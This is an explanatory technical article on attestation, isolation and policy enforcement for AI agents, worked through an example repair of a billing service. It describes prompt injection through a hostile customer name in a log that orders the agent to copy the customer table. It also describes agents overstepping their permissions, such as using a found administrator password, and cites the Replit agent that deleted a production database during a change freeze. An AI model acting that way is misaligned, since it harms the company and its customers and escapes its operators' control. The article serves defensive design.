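# Runtime attestation, isolation and policy enforcement for AI agents

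## What an agentic workload is and what ordinary runtimes do not check

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action, receives the result and continues until the task ends. The agent may run a command, edit a file, query a database or change a live system. Three kinds of protection apply while it runs. Attestation gives another party signed evidence of which software and configuration a machine has loaded. Isolation puts barriers between the agent and the rest of the machine and network. Policy enforcement checks each action against rules before it takes effect. In production, agents mostly run on the same container platforms as other server software, but engineers designed those platforms for a different kind of program.

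### The agent loop

The model itself only produces text. Around it sits the harness, ordinary code that passes text to the model and carries out the actions the model requests. The two work in a loop:

1. The harness sends the model the task, a description of each available tool, and a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function (a shell command, a database query, a web request) with particular arguments.
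3. The harness runs the function.
4. The harness adds the result to the record and starts again from step 1.

These pieces often run in different places. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) describes systems in which a remote service runs the model, one local container takes the user's requests and coordinates the loop, and other containers run the tools. For coding tasks, each request gets its own terminal container with a `bash()` tool that lets the model run commands and tests and change files.

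The harness does not have to act on a tool call immediately. *ToolSched* (2026), which is about sharing a machine's resources among several agents, points out that OpenAI's chat interface requires the harness to include the tool's result in its next request but sets no deadline for sending that request. The harness can also run a security check during this delay, whether the check takes a millisecond or waits overnight for a person's approval.

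Suppose a company's billing service has stopped issuing invoices, and an engineer asks an agent to find and fix the fault. The agent reads the service's logs and finds that the newest version of the code writes to a column missing from the invoices table. It searches the code, edits two files, and writes a migration, a short script that changes a database's structure. When the tests pass, it applies the migration to the production database, the live one that holds customers' records, and reads the logs again to see whether invoices are going out. This might take forty turns of the loop, nearly all of them reads or edits to a copy of the code. The turn that changes the production database is riskier, because a bad migration can delete records the company needs.

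### Containers and the controls around them

A container packages an application with the libraries it depends on, so that the application behaves the same way wherever it runs (Kubernetes, *Containers*). The package is stored on disk as a container image. A running container is a group of processes with a restricted view of the machine's files, network and other processes.

The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls every program's access to memory, files, devices and network connections. All containers on one host share that host's kernel, which Ubuntu's *What are containers?* identifies as a difference from virtual machines. Sharing a kernel makes containers light and quick to start, but a kernel flaw that a program in one container can reach may expose every other container on the host.

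An orchestrator decides which machine runs which containers, restarts the ones that crash and limits each container's memory and processor time. Kubernetes, the standard orchestrator for cloud software, starts containers in small groups called Pods. The container engine and the orchestrator together form the runtime.

A service account gives a Pod a non-human identity. An administrator grants permissions to the account and assigns it to the Pod at creation. Kubernetes then gives the Pod a short-lived token and keeps renewing it. According to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*, if nobody chooses an account, the Pod receives a default one with almost no permissions.

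An image signature lets anyone check who signed an image and that the image has not changed since. With the Sigstore project's tools, the signer logs in through a provider such as Google or GitHub, and a certificate authority uses that login to confirm the signer's identity and issue a short-lived certificate. The signer then signs the image's digest, a cryptographic hash that changes if any part of the image changes.

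### How an agent differs from an ordinary service

An engineer can find out what a billing service can do by reading its code. The service takes an order, computes the tax, writes a row to the database and sends an email. Different inputs lead down different branches, but all the branches exist at deployment, so an administrator can write permissions and network rules to match. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) argue in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that nobody can list an agent's calls in advance, because a model selects each action and composes its parameters while the program runs.

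That argument is slightly too broad for a harness that offers only three narrow tools (read a log, run the tests, propose a code change), because there are then only three kinds of action, and only their order and arguments stay open. The argument holds in full once one of the tools is a shell. `python repair.py` is a single tool call, but the agent may have written `repair.py` a minute earlier, and the script can do anything its container permits. Inspecting the call shows only a harmless-looking command. Rules about tool calls therefore cannot replace barriers around the code those calls start.

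Agents also treat input differently. The billing service treats a line in a log as data, but a language model receives its instructions and data as one stream of text. Edera, a company that sells a hardened container runtime, traces prompt injection to this lack of separation. In prompt injection, a model treats text in a file, web page or tool result as an instruction. For example, the billing service might write customers' company names to its log, and one customer might have registered a name containing an order to copy the customer table to an outside address. The agent reads the log as part of its job. It may well ignore the order, but if it obeys, it acts with all the permissions that the engineer gave it for the repair. Ordinary services have a related weakness in SQL injection, where a database executes user input as a command. Programmers can prevent this by keeping commands and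 data in separate channels, but a model's input has only one channel.

Each step of an agent's work can change the files, installed software and running processes that the next step depends on. *TenonAgent* (2026) therefore describes that work as one long-lived, stateful program rather than a series of separate requests to a model. The developers of Kubernetes (2026) listed similar traits when they explained why they were building a new component for agents. They described an agent as a single, stateful, mostly idle workload that needs a lasting identity and a safe place to run untrusted code. They wrote that administrators could imitate this with existing parts by giving every agent a one-member set of Pods, a network name and a disk, but that this would be "an operational nightmare" at scale.

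The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes, defines an agentic workload as an application of one or more containers that uses AI to reason and act with some autonomy, and that can plan and control how its own execution continues. For security purposes, the workload must also include the connection to the model, the tools, the credentials and any code the agent writes as it runs.

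### Four sources of harm

The billing repair can go wrong because of hostile instructions, honest mistakes, a model that exceeds its permissions, or an attack from the machine running the agent. Attestation, isolation and policy enforcement protect against these to different degrees.

Hostile instructions can enter through almost anything the agent reads. *Agentao* (2026), which presents a harness with built-in policy checks, lists user prompts, documents, web pages, tool responses, plugins, code repositories and other agents. Policy enforcement helps because a rule against copying the customer table applies regardless of why the model requests the copy. Isolation helps because a sandbox (an execution environment with restricted access to files, processes, devices and the network) can stop the stolen data from leaving. Attestation does not help, because the attacker has changed only the input,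 so the machine's evidence about its software would still be genuine.

An agent can cause harm by mistake, without any attacker. It might apply the migration to the wrong database, or take a comment in the code for a current requirement. *Agentao* treats the language model as an unreliable but not malicious decision-maker that may misunderstand a policy or generalise too far from context. Isolation keeps faulty code away from live systems while the agent tests it. Policy enforcement stops mistakes that can be described in a rule, such as deleting a table. It will not stop a well-formed migration that computes the wrong tax, which only tests or a knowledgeable reviewer will catch.

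A model can also exceed its permissions while pursuing its task. For example, an agent whose database account cannot alter tables might find an administrator's password in a configuration file and use it. The agent has understood the task correctly, and no attacker has misled it. Such behavior is often hard to distinguish from a mistake, as when a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's production database in July 2025 during a freeze on changes. A sandbox without the configuration file, or a rule that refuses the administrator's account, works in either case, so nobody has to determine the motive first. Instructions in the prompt are a much weaker barrier because they depend on the same model whose conduct is in doubt. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that even a perfectly aligned agent needs limits on its authority, because alignment is a property of the model, while the agent's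 authority depends on how it is deployed.

A workload can be attacked from underneath by a hostile neighbour or a hostile host operator. A neighbour is another customer's program on the same machine, which might break out of its container through the shared kernel. Isolation guards against this, and its stronger forms give each workload its own kernel. An operator is harder to defend against, because whoever runs the host controls the software that enforces the sandbox. The company therefore needs a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor-protected area whose memory the operator cannot read. It also needs attestation, to verify what is running in that area before sending the database password there. CNCF recommends TEEs, and equivalent GPU features, for agents on shared infrastructure. A policy check helps against an operator only if it too runs where the operator cannot alter it.

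Attestation can also support defenses against the other harms. The production database could refuse connections from any agent whose host cannot prove that the approved harness and policy checks are in place. This proof would show that the model's choices have to pass through a check, but it would not improve the choices themselves.

### What the ordinary controls leave unchecked

Container platforms already have controls for identity, permissions, networking and logging. These controls work as intended for a service with fixed behaviour, but each leaves a gap when the program picks its own actions.

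| Ordinary control | What it covers | What it leaves unchecked | The gap in the billing repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image signature | The contents of the image and the identity of the signer | The prompt, the tools connected at run time and the model | The same signed image can run with altered instructions or a different model |
| Service account | What a Pod may do | Which task the Pod is doing at the moment | Rights meant for the migration are already open while the agent reads untrusted logs |
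| Network rules | Addresses and ports | The action inside the connection | A rule that opens the database port admits a harmless query and a deletion alike |
| Permission check on a request | Whether this account may make this request | The requests that came before | Reading customer records and posting to an outside site may each pass; together they leak data |
| Restart and rollback | The container and its image version | Effects outside the container | Deleted invoices stay deleted |
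| Audit log | Which account made which request to the cluster | Who asked the agent for the work, and what text prompted the action | An investigator finds the Pod's account name but neither the engineer nor the hostile log line |

Careful teams can narrow some of these gaps with existing methods. Oswal and Cadeddu describe an agent as a composition of model, framework, tools, software dependencies and container image. A team can put its standing instructions and tool definitions inside the image, where the signature will cover them, and CNCF recommends signing model files as well. But a customer who calls a model through a vendor's API has no model file to check, and the log lines the agent will read do not exist when the team signs the image.

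CNCF advises giving every agent instance its own identity and permissions that last only as long as the task, on the assumption that "every granted permission will eventually be used." CNCF's *Why cloud native belongs at the heart of agentic AI* (2026) describes a deployment in which each agent is a separate workload with its own identity and limits, and considers it wrong to run all agents in one process in production. Yet kagent, an open-source agent platform, first ran its agents inside one shared runtime, without Pods or service accounts of their own, because that was the simplest design, as Lin Sun recalled on the CNCF blog in July 2026. When several agents share a service account, the cluster cannot give them different permissions or tell them apart in its logs.

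Network rules are coarse by design. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* describes rules that select traffic by Pod, namespace, address range and port. Without such a rule, a Pod can open any outbound connection, and as of version 1.36 the interface offers no way to log the connections the rules allow or block. In an example from Oswal and Cadeddu, a network rule lets an agent reach a payments service but does not limit which payments it can make. A gateway that filters web requests by route is more precise, but it does not check the recipient or the amount, which are in the request body.

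The cluster's audit log records only requests to the Kubernetes API server, the component through which people and programs manage the cluster. Kubernetes' *Auditing* notes that the log records nothing until an administrator supplies a policy file. The migration goes directly from the agent's container to the database, bypassing the API server, so the log does not record it. The database may keep its own log, under the name of the account that the agent used. If that account belongs to the engineer, every later record will show the engineer making the change. Oswal and Cadeddu raise this problem about agents that use people's credentials. Their firm, Aurite AI, is building a product to fill these gaps, and their paper offers design reasoning without measurements. However, Kubernetes' own documentation supports their claims about accounts, networks and logs.

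Container platforms offer the least support for undoing an agent's actions, and a restart can add to the damage. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) examined what happens when a platform stops or replaces a container with an agent inside. Platform designers assume that a container is disposable, while designers of agent frameworks assume that a run can pause for days awaiting a person's approval and then resume. The study covered 433 open-source systems built with LangGraph, a widely used agent framework. Of the 265 systems that needed to keep state between requests, 99 (37.4%) would lose it in an ordinary restart. Among the 56 systems that pause for human input and could be assessed from their code, 23 would lose the paused run. The researchers then ran and interrupted 12 of the systems, and 14 of the 16 failures they had predicted from the code occurred.

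The finding about resumption is the most worrying for the billing repair. When a server picked up an interrupted run, it executed the interrupted step a second time. Mastouri and colleagues observed a repeated call to the model, not a doubled payment or email, but LangGraph's developers warn in their documentation that resuming may re-execute completed steps. If the agent's container stops after the agent has applied the migration but before it has saved the result, the agent may apply the migration again. Some migrations fail harmlessly the second time, but one that adds a late fee to every open invoice would charge customers twice. The sample consists of public GitHub projects with at least ten stars, so deployments inside large companies may do better.

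### How small error rates add up

Long runs make all of this more pressing. Suppose that each step goes wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that all $n$ steps succeed is then

$$P(\text{no errors}) = (1-p)^n \approx e^{-np},$$

where the approximation holds for small $p$. With $p = 0.001$ and $n = 1{,}000$ the result is $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.368$, or about 37%. Matt Garman, chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS), made this argument in December 2026 when introducing Greenlight, a service that checks agents' actions against rules. Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, quotes Garman's figure as "about a 35% success rate", slightly below the exact value. A repair of forty steps fares much better at the same error rate, with a 96% chance of no errors. To reach 99% over a thousand steps, the error rate per step would have to fall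 to about one in a hundred thousand.

Real errors are not independent. When they cluster, the formula overstates how many runs fail for a given average error rate and understates how many errors each failed run contains. Suppose that nine runs in ten contain no errors, while in the tenth the agent has misunderstood the task and errs on 1% of its steps. The average error rate is still 0.001, but about 90% of thousand-step runs now succeed, and each failed run contains around ten errors. Such clustering is plausible for agents because a wrong belief early in the record carries over into every later step. Oswal and Cadeddu mention agents' related tendency to retry persistently after a refusal, where a person would read the error message and stop.

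Many errors are also recoverable. If the agent breaks a test, it reads the failure and edits the code again. If it repairs nine errors in ten before they do any harm, the effective error rate drops to 0.0001, and the chance of finishing a thousand steps without lasting damage rises to about 90%. The rate that matters is therefore the rate of errors that nobody reverses. In the billing repair, the agent can fix a typing error in a source file with one more turn of the loop, but a migration that drops the wrong column may destroy every record since the last backup. Garman's calculation treats these errors the same, so it is a poor forecast, though still a fair warning against judging an agent by its success on single steps.

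An error rate measured on ordinary runs cannot be used to estimate how often prompt injection will succeed. An attacker chooses the text, can plant it in many places, and can time it to take effect while the agent has rights over the production database.

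## How remote attestation proves which software is running

In the billing repair, the agent's harness and policy checks run on the worker, a virtual machine in a cloud provider's data centre. Before sending the worker a key to the production database, the company uses remote attestation to get evidence that the worker started from the approved image, on genuine hardware that prevents the provider from accessing it. A tampered copy could report the same version number as the approved software, so the evidence has to come from something that the worker's software cannot alter.

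### Five roles and two message patterns

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, set out a common vocabulary for this exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as RFC 9334 in January 2023. Five of their roles matter here:

- The attester produces evidence about itself. Here it is the worker.
- The verifier compares the evidence with expected values and signs a result. The company's security team might run one, or rent one.
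- The relying party uses the result to grant or refuse access. Here it is the key service that holds the database key.
- The endorser vouches for the attester's hardware. This is usually the chip maker.
- The reference value provider supplies the expected measurements. Chip makers do this for firmware, and the company's build system does it for the worker's image.

When the verifier is separate from the relying party, in this case the key service, the key service can trust one verifier's signature. It then doesn't have to handle each chip maker's evidence format or keep up with firmware versions and their flaws.

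The worker's evidence can reach the verifier in two ways. In the passport model, the worker sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows that result to the key service, as a traveller shows a passport at a border. In the background-check model, the worker gives its evidence to the key service, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result.

A passport can serve several relying parties and still works during a short verifier outage, but it describes the worker's state when the verifier issued it. A background check gives a more recent result, but it makes the key service depend on a live call to the verifier. It may also show the key service details in the raw evidence that would help an attacker, such as an old firmware version. For a key that can alter every customer's invoices, the more recent result is worth the live call.

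### Measured boot and the extend operation

A device starts collecting evidence at power-on. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, it first runs code in read-only memory, which measures the bootloader (takes a cryptographic hash of it), stores the measurement safely and only then runs the bootloader. The bootloader does the same for the kernel, and the kernel can do the same for an application. Each component's measurement is therefore stored before that component can interfere with anything. Nothing measures the read-only code itself, so the verifier has to rely on the manufacturer's endorsement of it.

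The measurements go into a register that software can extend but not overwrite. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry body, specifies the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with a set of such registers. TCG's *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019) defines the extend operation as

$$r_{\text{new}} = H(r_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m),$$

where $H$ is a hash function, $m$ is the new measurement and $\|$ joins two strings end to end. With a bootloader measurement $a$ and a kernel measurement $b$, a register that starts at $r_0$ ends at $H(H(r_0 \,\|\, a) \,\|\, b)$.

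Real hash values are too long to follow by eye, but a toy function shows the effect. In this example, $r_{\text{new}} = (10\,r_{\text{old}} + m) \bmod 97$ replaces $H$, the register starts at 0, and the measurements are 12 for the bootloader and 45 for the kernel.

| What the machine loads | Register after one component | Final register |
|---|---|---|
| Bootloader (12), then kernel (45) | 12 | 68 |
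| Kernel (45), then bootloader (12) | 45 | 74 |
| Altered bootloader (13), then kernel (45) | 13 | 78 |

Swapping the order or altering one component changes the final value. The real function has to be a cryptographic hash because the toy function is easy to cheat. The altered bootloader, which measures the kernel, could extend the register with 35 instead of 45, and the register would end at the approved value of 68. With a hash such as SHA-384, nobody knows a practical way to find a value that brings the register back to the approved result.

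The verifier cannot tell from the final register value which components were measured, so the machine also keeps an event log that lists every measurement in order. The verifier repeats the extend operations from the log and checks that the result matches the register value. If an attacker edits the log, the two no longer match, so the log needs no protection of its own.

Measured boot records the software that runs but does not block bad software. Somebody else decides later whether to trust the machine. Powell (2022) describes this in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* as delegating the decision to the owner of the virtual machine, who can withhold secrets from it.

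### The quote, the nonce and the certificate chain

A remote verifier cannot read the worker's registers, so the hardware has to sign their contents in a statement called a quote. On a machine with Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), the worker first requests a report of its own measurements from the TDX module, Intel's software layer between the host and the protected virtual machine. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* explains that the report carries an authentication code that only the same machine can check. A small protected program on that machine, the Quoting Enclave, checks the authentication code and signs the report with a key that outsiders can verify.

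The verifier then checks a chain of certificates. The machine's provisioning key certifies the Quoting Enclave's signing key, and Intel certifies the provisioning key. If every signature is valid and Intel has revoked none of the keys, the quote came from a genuine Intel processor.

On AMD chips, a security processor derives the signing key from a secret unique to that chip and from the version numbers of its firmware, and AMD certifies the key. Different firmware versions produce different keys, so a machine with outdated firmware cannot sign as though it had the newest.

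An attacker could record a quote from a healthy worker, tamper with the worker, and replay the old quote, whose signature would still be valid. To prevent this, the verifier chooses a nonce, a single-use random number, and the worker places it in a 64-byte field of the report before the hardware signs the report. A quote that contains the nonce must have been created after the verifier chose it. Birkholz and colleagues also describe timestamps and periodically changing identifiers as ways to show freshness, but note that many TEEs have no trusted clock of their own.

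The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the measurements may be older. If the worker booted three weeks ago, a quote signed today contains measurements from that boot. Software started since then appears in the quote only if something measured it.

A nonce also does not prevent relaying, in which a tampered machine passes the verifier's nonce to an honest machine and presents the honest machine's quote as its own. The usual defence ties the quote to an encryption key. In Powell's account for AMD, the virtual machine generates a key pair and puts a hash of the public key in the report's 64-byte field. The company then encrypts its secret to that public key, and only the machine that produced the quote holds the private key. Hashing the nonce and the public key together allows the field to cover both.

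### What AMD, Intel and AWS measure

AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX are TEEs that hold a whole virtual machine and encrypt its memory so that the hypervisor, the host software that runs virtual machines, cannot read it. In Powell's threat model, the cloud provider is trusted only to keep the machine available, and might run a malicious hypervisor or start the machine from an altered image.

On SEV-SNP, the hypervisor loads the first pages of memory, and AMD's firmware extends a launch digest with the contents and type of each page. The attestation report contains this digest, the chip's identifier, a policy that covers settings such as debugging, and several firmware version numbers, including the current and committed versions. An operator can try newer firmware and then roll back to the committed version, but not to an older one, so Powell treats the current version as informational and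 suggests checking whether the committed version fixes the flaws that matter.

The digest does not cover some launch data. *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, notes that AMD's firmware does not measure the contents of the CPUID page, which lists the processor's features for the virtual machine. The firmware instead checks those values against a policy, which helps only if the kernel relies on that page throughout the boot.

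TDX has one launch register and four runtime registers for later stages. The launch register covers the initial memory, mainly the virtual firmware. That firmware and the software after it extend the runtime registers with their configuration, the kernel, the kernel's command line and the initial file system. Applications can use the runtime registers too. Phala, which hosts containers in protected virtual machines, extends the last of them with a hash of the customer's container configuration.

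Without a step like Phala's, the evidence may not be specific enough for the billing repair. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes this problem in the version of Kubernetes that the company sells, where each protected virtual machine is an entire node and the launch measurement cannot include containers that start afterwards. Two Pods on the same node produce the same evidence even if they run different containers. A key service that checked only the launch measurement would give the billing database's key to any Pod on the node that requested it.

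AWS offers a different arrangement called Nitro Enclaves. AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?* (2025) describes an enclave as a small virtual machine, carved out of a rented server, with no permanent storage, login or outside network connection. It can communicate only with its parent server. An enclave can request an attestation document, which, according to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, can contain six measurements:

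| Register | What the hash covers |
|---|---|
| PCR0 | The enclave's image file |
| PCR1 | The kernel and the files it needs to start |
| PCR2 | The application |
| PCR3 | The permissions role of the parent server |
| PCR4 | The identifier of the parent server |
| PCR8 | The certificate used to sign the image |

An enclave started in debug mode reports zeros for all of these values, so a rule that lists real values rejects it automatically. The larger difference from AMD and Intel is that AWS's own hypervisor signs the document, so a customer has to trust AWS for the evidence itself. That is acceptable for a company that wants protection from administrators of its own parent server, but not for one that wants protection from its cloud provider.

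### Adding evidence from a GPU

If the company runs the model on rented GPUs, the records that the agent reads will pass through those GPUs, which the processor's quote does not cover. Intel (2026) explains how its commercial verifier, Trust Authority, combines evidence from the processor and the GPUs. Software in the virtual machine collects a TDX quote from the processor and a separate report from the driver of each NVIDIA GPU, for up to eight GPUs at once. Trust Authority checks the quote and forwards the GPU reports to NVIDIA's verifier, which compares them with NVIDIA's reference values for the driver and the GPU's firmware. Trust Authority then issues one signed token with both sets of results.

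Intel advises against checking the GPU alone, because the protected virtual machine has to establish trust in the GPU and encrypt the traffic between them. The combined check depends on services from both Intel and NVIDIA. When NVIDIA's verifier is down, Intel's Trust Authority issues no token, so the system fails closed and the worker waits. A local verifier reduces this dependence but still fetches NVIDIA's reference values and certificate status.

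Valid evidence from a processor and a GPU does not prove that the two belong together, because the GPU report might come from another machine. To address this, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, proposes a result format with a field for whether the verifier has proved that the components are bound to one another. The engineers expect a relying party to release secrets only if every component passes.

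The draft assumes that the set of GPUs does not change after deployment, so the operator has to block anyone from plugging in another one. It also assumes that the GPUs do not share confidential data over direct links, which is awkward for a model too large for a single GPU.

### Releasing or withholding the database key

In the billing repair, the worker runs on TDX, and the company has approved release 41 of its image. The agent has finished testing the migration and needs the key that decrypts the database password. With a background check, the exchange goes as follows:

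1. The worker asks the key service for the key. The key service obtains a nonce from the verifier and passes it on.
2. The worker generates a key pair in protected memory, hashes the nonce and the public key together, and requests a quote that contains this hash.
3. The worker sends the quote, the event log and the public key to the key service, which forwards them to the verifier.
4. The verifier checks the certificate chain to Intel, the firmware versions, the debug setting and the hash. It then compares the measurements with the reference values for release 41.
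5. The verifier signs a result that identifies the worker as release 41.
6. The key service applies its own rule, which allows release 41 to have the billing key. It encrypts the key to the worker's public key and sends it.

The cloud provider carries these messages but can read neither the key nor the memory in which the worker decrypts it.

Now a developer updates a log-parsing library, builds a new image and deploys it on a Tuesday without telling the security team. The new worker boots normally and asks for the same key. The verifier finds the following, with invented and shortened values:

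| Measurement | Expected for release 41 | In Tuesday's quote | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual firmware | `9c41…` | `9c41…` | Yes |
| Kernel and boot options | `52fa…` | `52fa…` | Yes |
| Worker image | `7be0…` | `d318…` | No |

The signature is valid, the nonce is correct and the hardware is genuine. But the verifier reports that the worker does not comply, so the key service withholds the key. The agent can still read logs and edit its copy of the code, but it cannot apply the migration.

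A security patch and a planted back door both change the hash, so a person has to find out which one the new library contains. The company can then return to release 41 or approve the new image. An engineer trying to fix failing invoices at two in the morning may be tempted to relax the rule instead, so the permission to edit reference values needs as much protection as the key.

Withholding keys also doesn't protect a key that the service has already released. An attacker who takes over an approved worker after step 6 gets its key too. Short-lived keys limit the damage because the worker must return with a new quote, but that quote will still match release 41 unless something has measured the attacker's changes.

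AWS has built a similar exchange into its Key Management Service, which acts as both verifier and relying party. A customer writes the expected image hash into the key's access policy, under a condition that corresponds to PCR0, as AWS's *Amazon KMS condition keys for Amazon Nitro Enclaves* explains. The service compares this value with the one in the attestation document and encrypts its response with the public key in that document. However, AWS notes that the default policy for a new key gives the owning account full access, including the right to decrypt. Until the customer removes that right, an administrator can obtain the secret without an enclave.

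### Keeping the reference values current

Legitimate updates change measurements far more often than attackers do, so most of the work of attestation is keeping the expected values up to date. One boot of an Ubuntu machine in strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events* produced 136 measured events. The boot loader of systemd, the software that starts most Linux systems, measures its own configuration file and the kernel's command line, so editing a single boot option is enough to change a register.

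The number of valid values also multiplies when several components share a register. If the company's machines have three firmware versions, two kernels and four worker images in use at once, a shared register can have $3 \times 2 \times 4 = 24$ valid final values. Giving each component its own register reduces the total to $3 + 2 + 4 = 9$. With an event log, the verifier can instead check each entry separately.

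For each update, the team has to add the new image's measurements to the verifier, then deploy the image, and then remove the old measurements once the old workers have stopped. If the team deploys the image before adding its measurements, the new workers get no keys. If it never removes the old measurements, an attacker can start an old image with known flaws and still pass every check.

Birkholz and colleagues also allow a verifier to accept a range or a set of values instead of one exact hash. Requiring a minimum version suits firmware, as the Linux kernel documentation on TDX illustrates. A cloud provider can update the TDX module while protected machines are running, which changes one version number in their later quotes. If the verifier required an exact match for that number, it would reject healthy workers after a routine patch.

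For its enclaves, AWS recommends combining PCR3 with PCR8, which identifies the image's signing certificate and stays the same from one image to the next. This check doesn't need updating for every release, but it accepts any image signed with that certificate, including old ones with known flaws. Tuesday's image would also have passed if the build system had signed it automatically. The exact hash is safer for a key to a production database, provided that the team can update it for every release.

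The chip maker requires some of the upkeep. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, verifiers need revocation lists and version data that currently expire 30 days after download, and production systems must keep a local copy instead of requesting them from Intel each time. Operators also have to register a machine with Intel again after certain firmware fixes or a processor swap.

Several organisations therefore have to supply values for one worker. IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* includes a March 2026 draft of a common format they could use to send reference values and endorsements to verifiers. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* provides a more basic remedy, a form for recording each layer's deployed configuration and the person or team responsible for it.

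### What the company must still trust

A successful check leaves the company with fewer things to trust, but it still has to trust the chip maker's design, factory process for installing keys and certificate authority, since anyone with a valid signing key can forge evidence. Physical attacks can extract such keys from some hardware. The company also has to trust the verifier. An attacker who can edit the verifier's reference values, or who controls the build system that supplies them, can get unapproved software past the check without forging evidence.

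Matching measurements show that the approved software started, but that software can still have bugs. If release 41 has a flaw that lets a hostile log line run a command, every worker running it will still produce matching measurements. Like an image signature, the measurements may also leave out the prompt, the connected tools and the model.

The measurements may not identify the machine's owner either. Someone who obtains a copy of release 41 can run it on a rented machine with genuine Intel hardware, feed it different instructions, and produce the same measurements as the company's worker. Birkholz and colleagues warn about a similar case, in which a company wants to admit only its own laptops to its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. The key service therefore needs another check, such as AMD's chip identifier, the parent server's identifier in PCR4, or a separate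 workload identity, before it releases the database key.

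## What attestation can show about an AI agent

Attestation identifies the software that a machine has loaded, but an agent's behavior also depends on the text it reads and the code it writes afterwards. If the billing agent follows the instruction in the hostile log line to copy the customer table, its worker is still running release 41, and a fresh quote would match the approved measurements.

### What the company can measure

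The worker's image includes the harness and the policy checks. The company can also measure other parts of the agent, but each measurement leaves out something that can still change how the agent behaves.

| Part of the agent | What a matching hash shows | What can still change during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The approved code carries out the tool calls | Packages that the agent installs and scripts that it writes |
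| Model weights | The approved model produces the text | The record of the task, which the model reads at every turn |
| System prompt | The standing instructions are the approved ones | Log lines, web pages and tool results that join them in the model's input |
| Tool definitions | The model sees the approved names, descriptions and parameters | The code and data behind a tool that runs elsewhere |
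| Policy file | The checks apply the approved rules | Which requests arrive, and in what order |

The harness could also measure some of what changes. For example, it could hash `repair.py` before running it and extend a runtime register with the hash. But the verifier has no expected value for a script the agent has just written, so it can neither approve nor reject the hash. The hash would still help an investigator determine later which script ran.

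### When the model is a remote service

A company that uses a vendor's model has no weights to hash, because the harness only exchanges text with the vendor. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* that the measured code check the vendor's certificate against a stored copy before sending anything. This check shows that the harness reached the genuine vendor, but not which weights produced the answer or whether the vendor changed the model and kept its name. Jin and colleagues leave it to the verifier to decide whether to trust such services.

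Calling a vendor's model also weakens the confidentiality that the TEE provides. The agent's log lines and database rows leave protected memory when the harness sends them in a request, and the vendor can read them. The company can avoid this by running a model with downloadable weights on its own attested GPUs. The vendor could instead run its model in a TEE and provide its own evidence, but it would also have to publish expected values for customers to check that evidence against.

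### Checking the model, tools and prompt

Simple comparisons can catch changes to an agent that an identity check misses. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) built a set of checks for agents that exchange requests across organisations. Before the model runs, their code compares the model in use with the approved one, checks a tool's module and function name, and compares a hash of the system prompt with the approved hash. They tried 14 attacks on five models in a simulated group of universities, usually with 75 trials per attack.

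Without these comparisons, a substituted model went unnoticed in every trial because it did the work and nothing in its answers revealed the substitution. With them, the code stopped every trial with a substituted model, a replaced tool (up from 81%) or an altered system prompt (up from 27%). The 100% rates follow largely from the design, because each attack changes a value that the code compares. The tool check would presumably miss an edit inside a function that kept its name.

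Prompt injection changes none of those values. The agents resisted it in 51% of trials with no defences and in 52% with all of them. Across all the attacks, the share stopped rose from 43% to 84%, but some of that increase came from separate identity and permission checks.

The experiment did not involve hardware attestation. "We do not measure binaries, containers, or the host," Nguyen and Husain write, because everything ran in one simulated process. The code ran its check only once, when a request entered the simulation, and did not check agents that the request reached later. Nguyen and Husain have separately released a package in which the calling agent's host reports the configuration, but a compromised host could falsify that report.

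### Omega: many agents in one protected machine

Hardware can vouch for the software that takes such measurements. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, describe Omega, a system that runs agents and their model on an AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine and an NVIDIA GPU with protected memory. An obvious design would give each agent its own protected virtual machine, but each one takes about 18 seconds to start, and a host can run only about 500 of them. Omega puts many agents in one protected machine and uses AMD's privilege levels to separate them:

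- At level 0, the most privileged, a small monitor measures the rest of the software as it boots and controls which memory the other levels can use.
- At level 1, a platform layer handles storage, the GPU and the network, and an orchestrator starts agents and checks their requests.
- At level 2, the agents and the model service run. Each agent has its own memory and no direct network access, so its messages have to pass through level 1.

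The arrangement saves memory and time, but a flaw in level 1 could expose every agent in the machine. If each agent ran in a separate virtual machine, a flaw in one machine would expose only the agent inside it.

An agent may combine one company's model, another's adapter (a small set of extra weights that adjusts the model) and a third's tools. Omega's differential attestation lets a user check all of these parts without measuring everything again for each request:

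1. The user sends a nonce. Omega returns a hardware report that covers the nonce, the GPU's own report and a public key for an encrypted connection. The user checks this report once.
2. When an application first runs, Omega measures its code, model, adapters and policy, and keeps the hashes in protected memory.
3. After each request, Omega measures only the user's input, the user's policy and the result. It combines these with the stored hashes in a report that the user can check.

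In the tests, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, or about 25 seconds in all. Attesting the input and output took 0.2 seconds, so a user who has already checked the rest waits far less. In the billing repair, the report could show that the approved model wrote the migration under the approved policy. This is more specific than showing that the worker started from release 41, but the migration might still be wrong.

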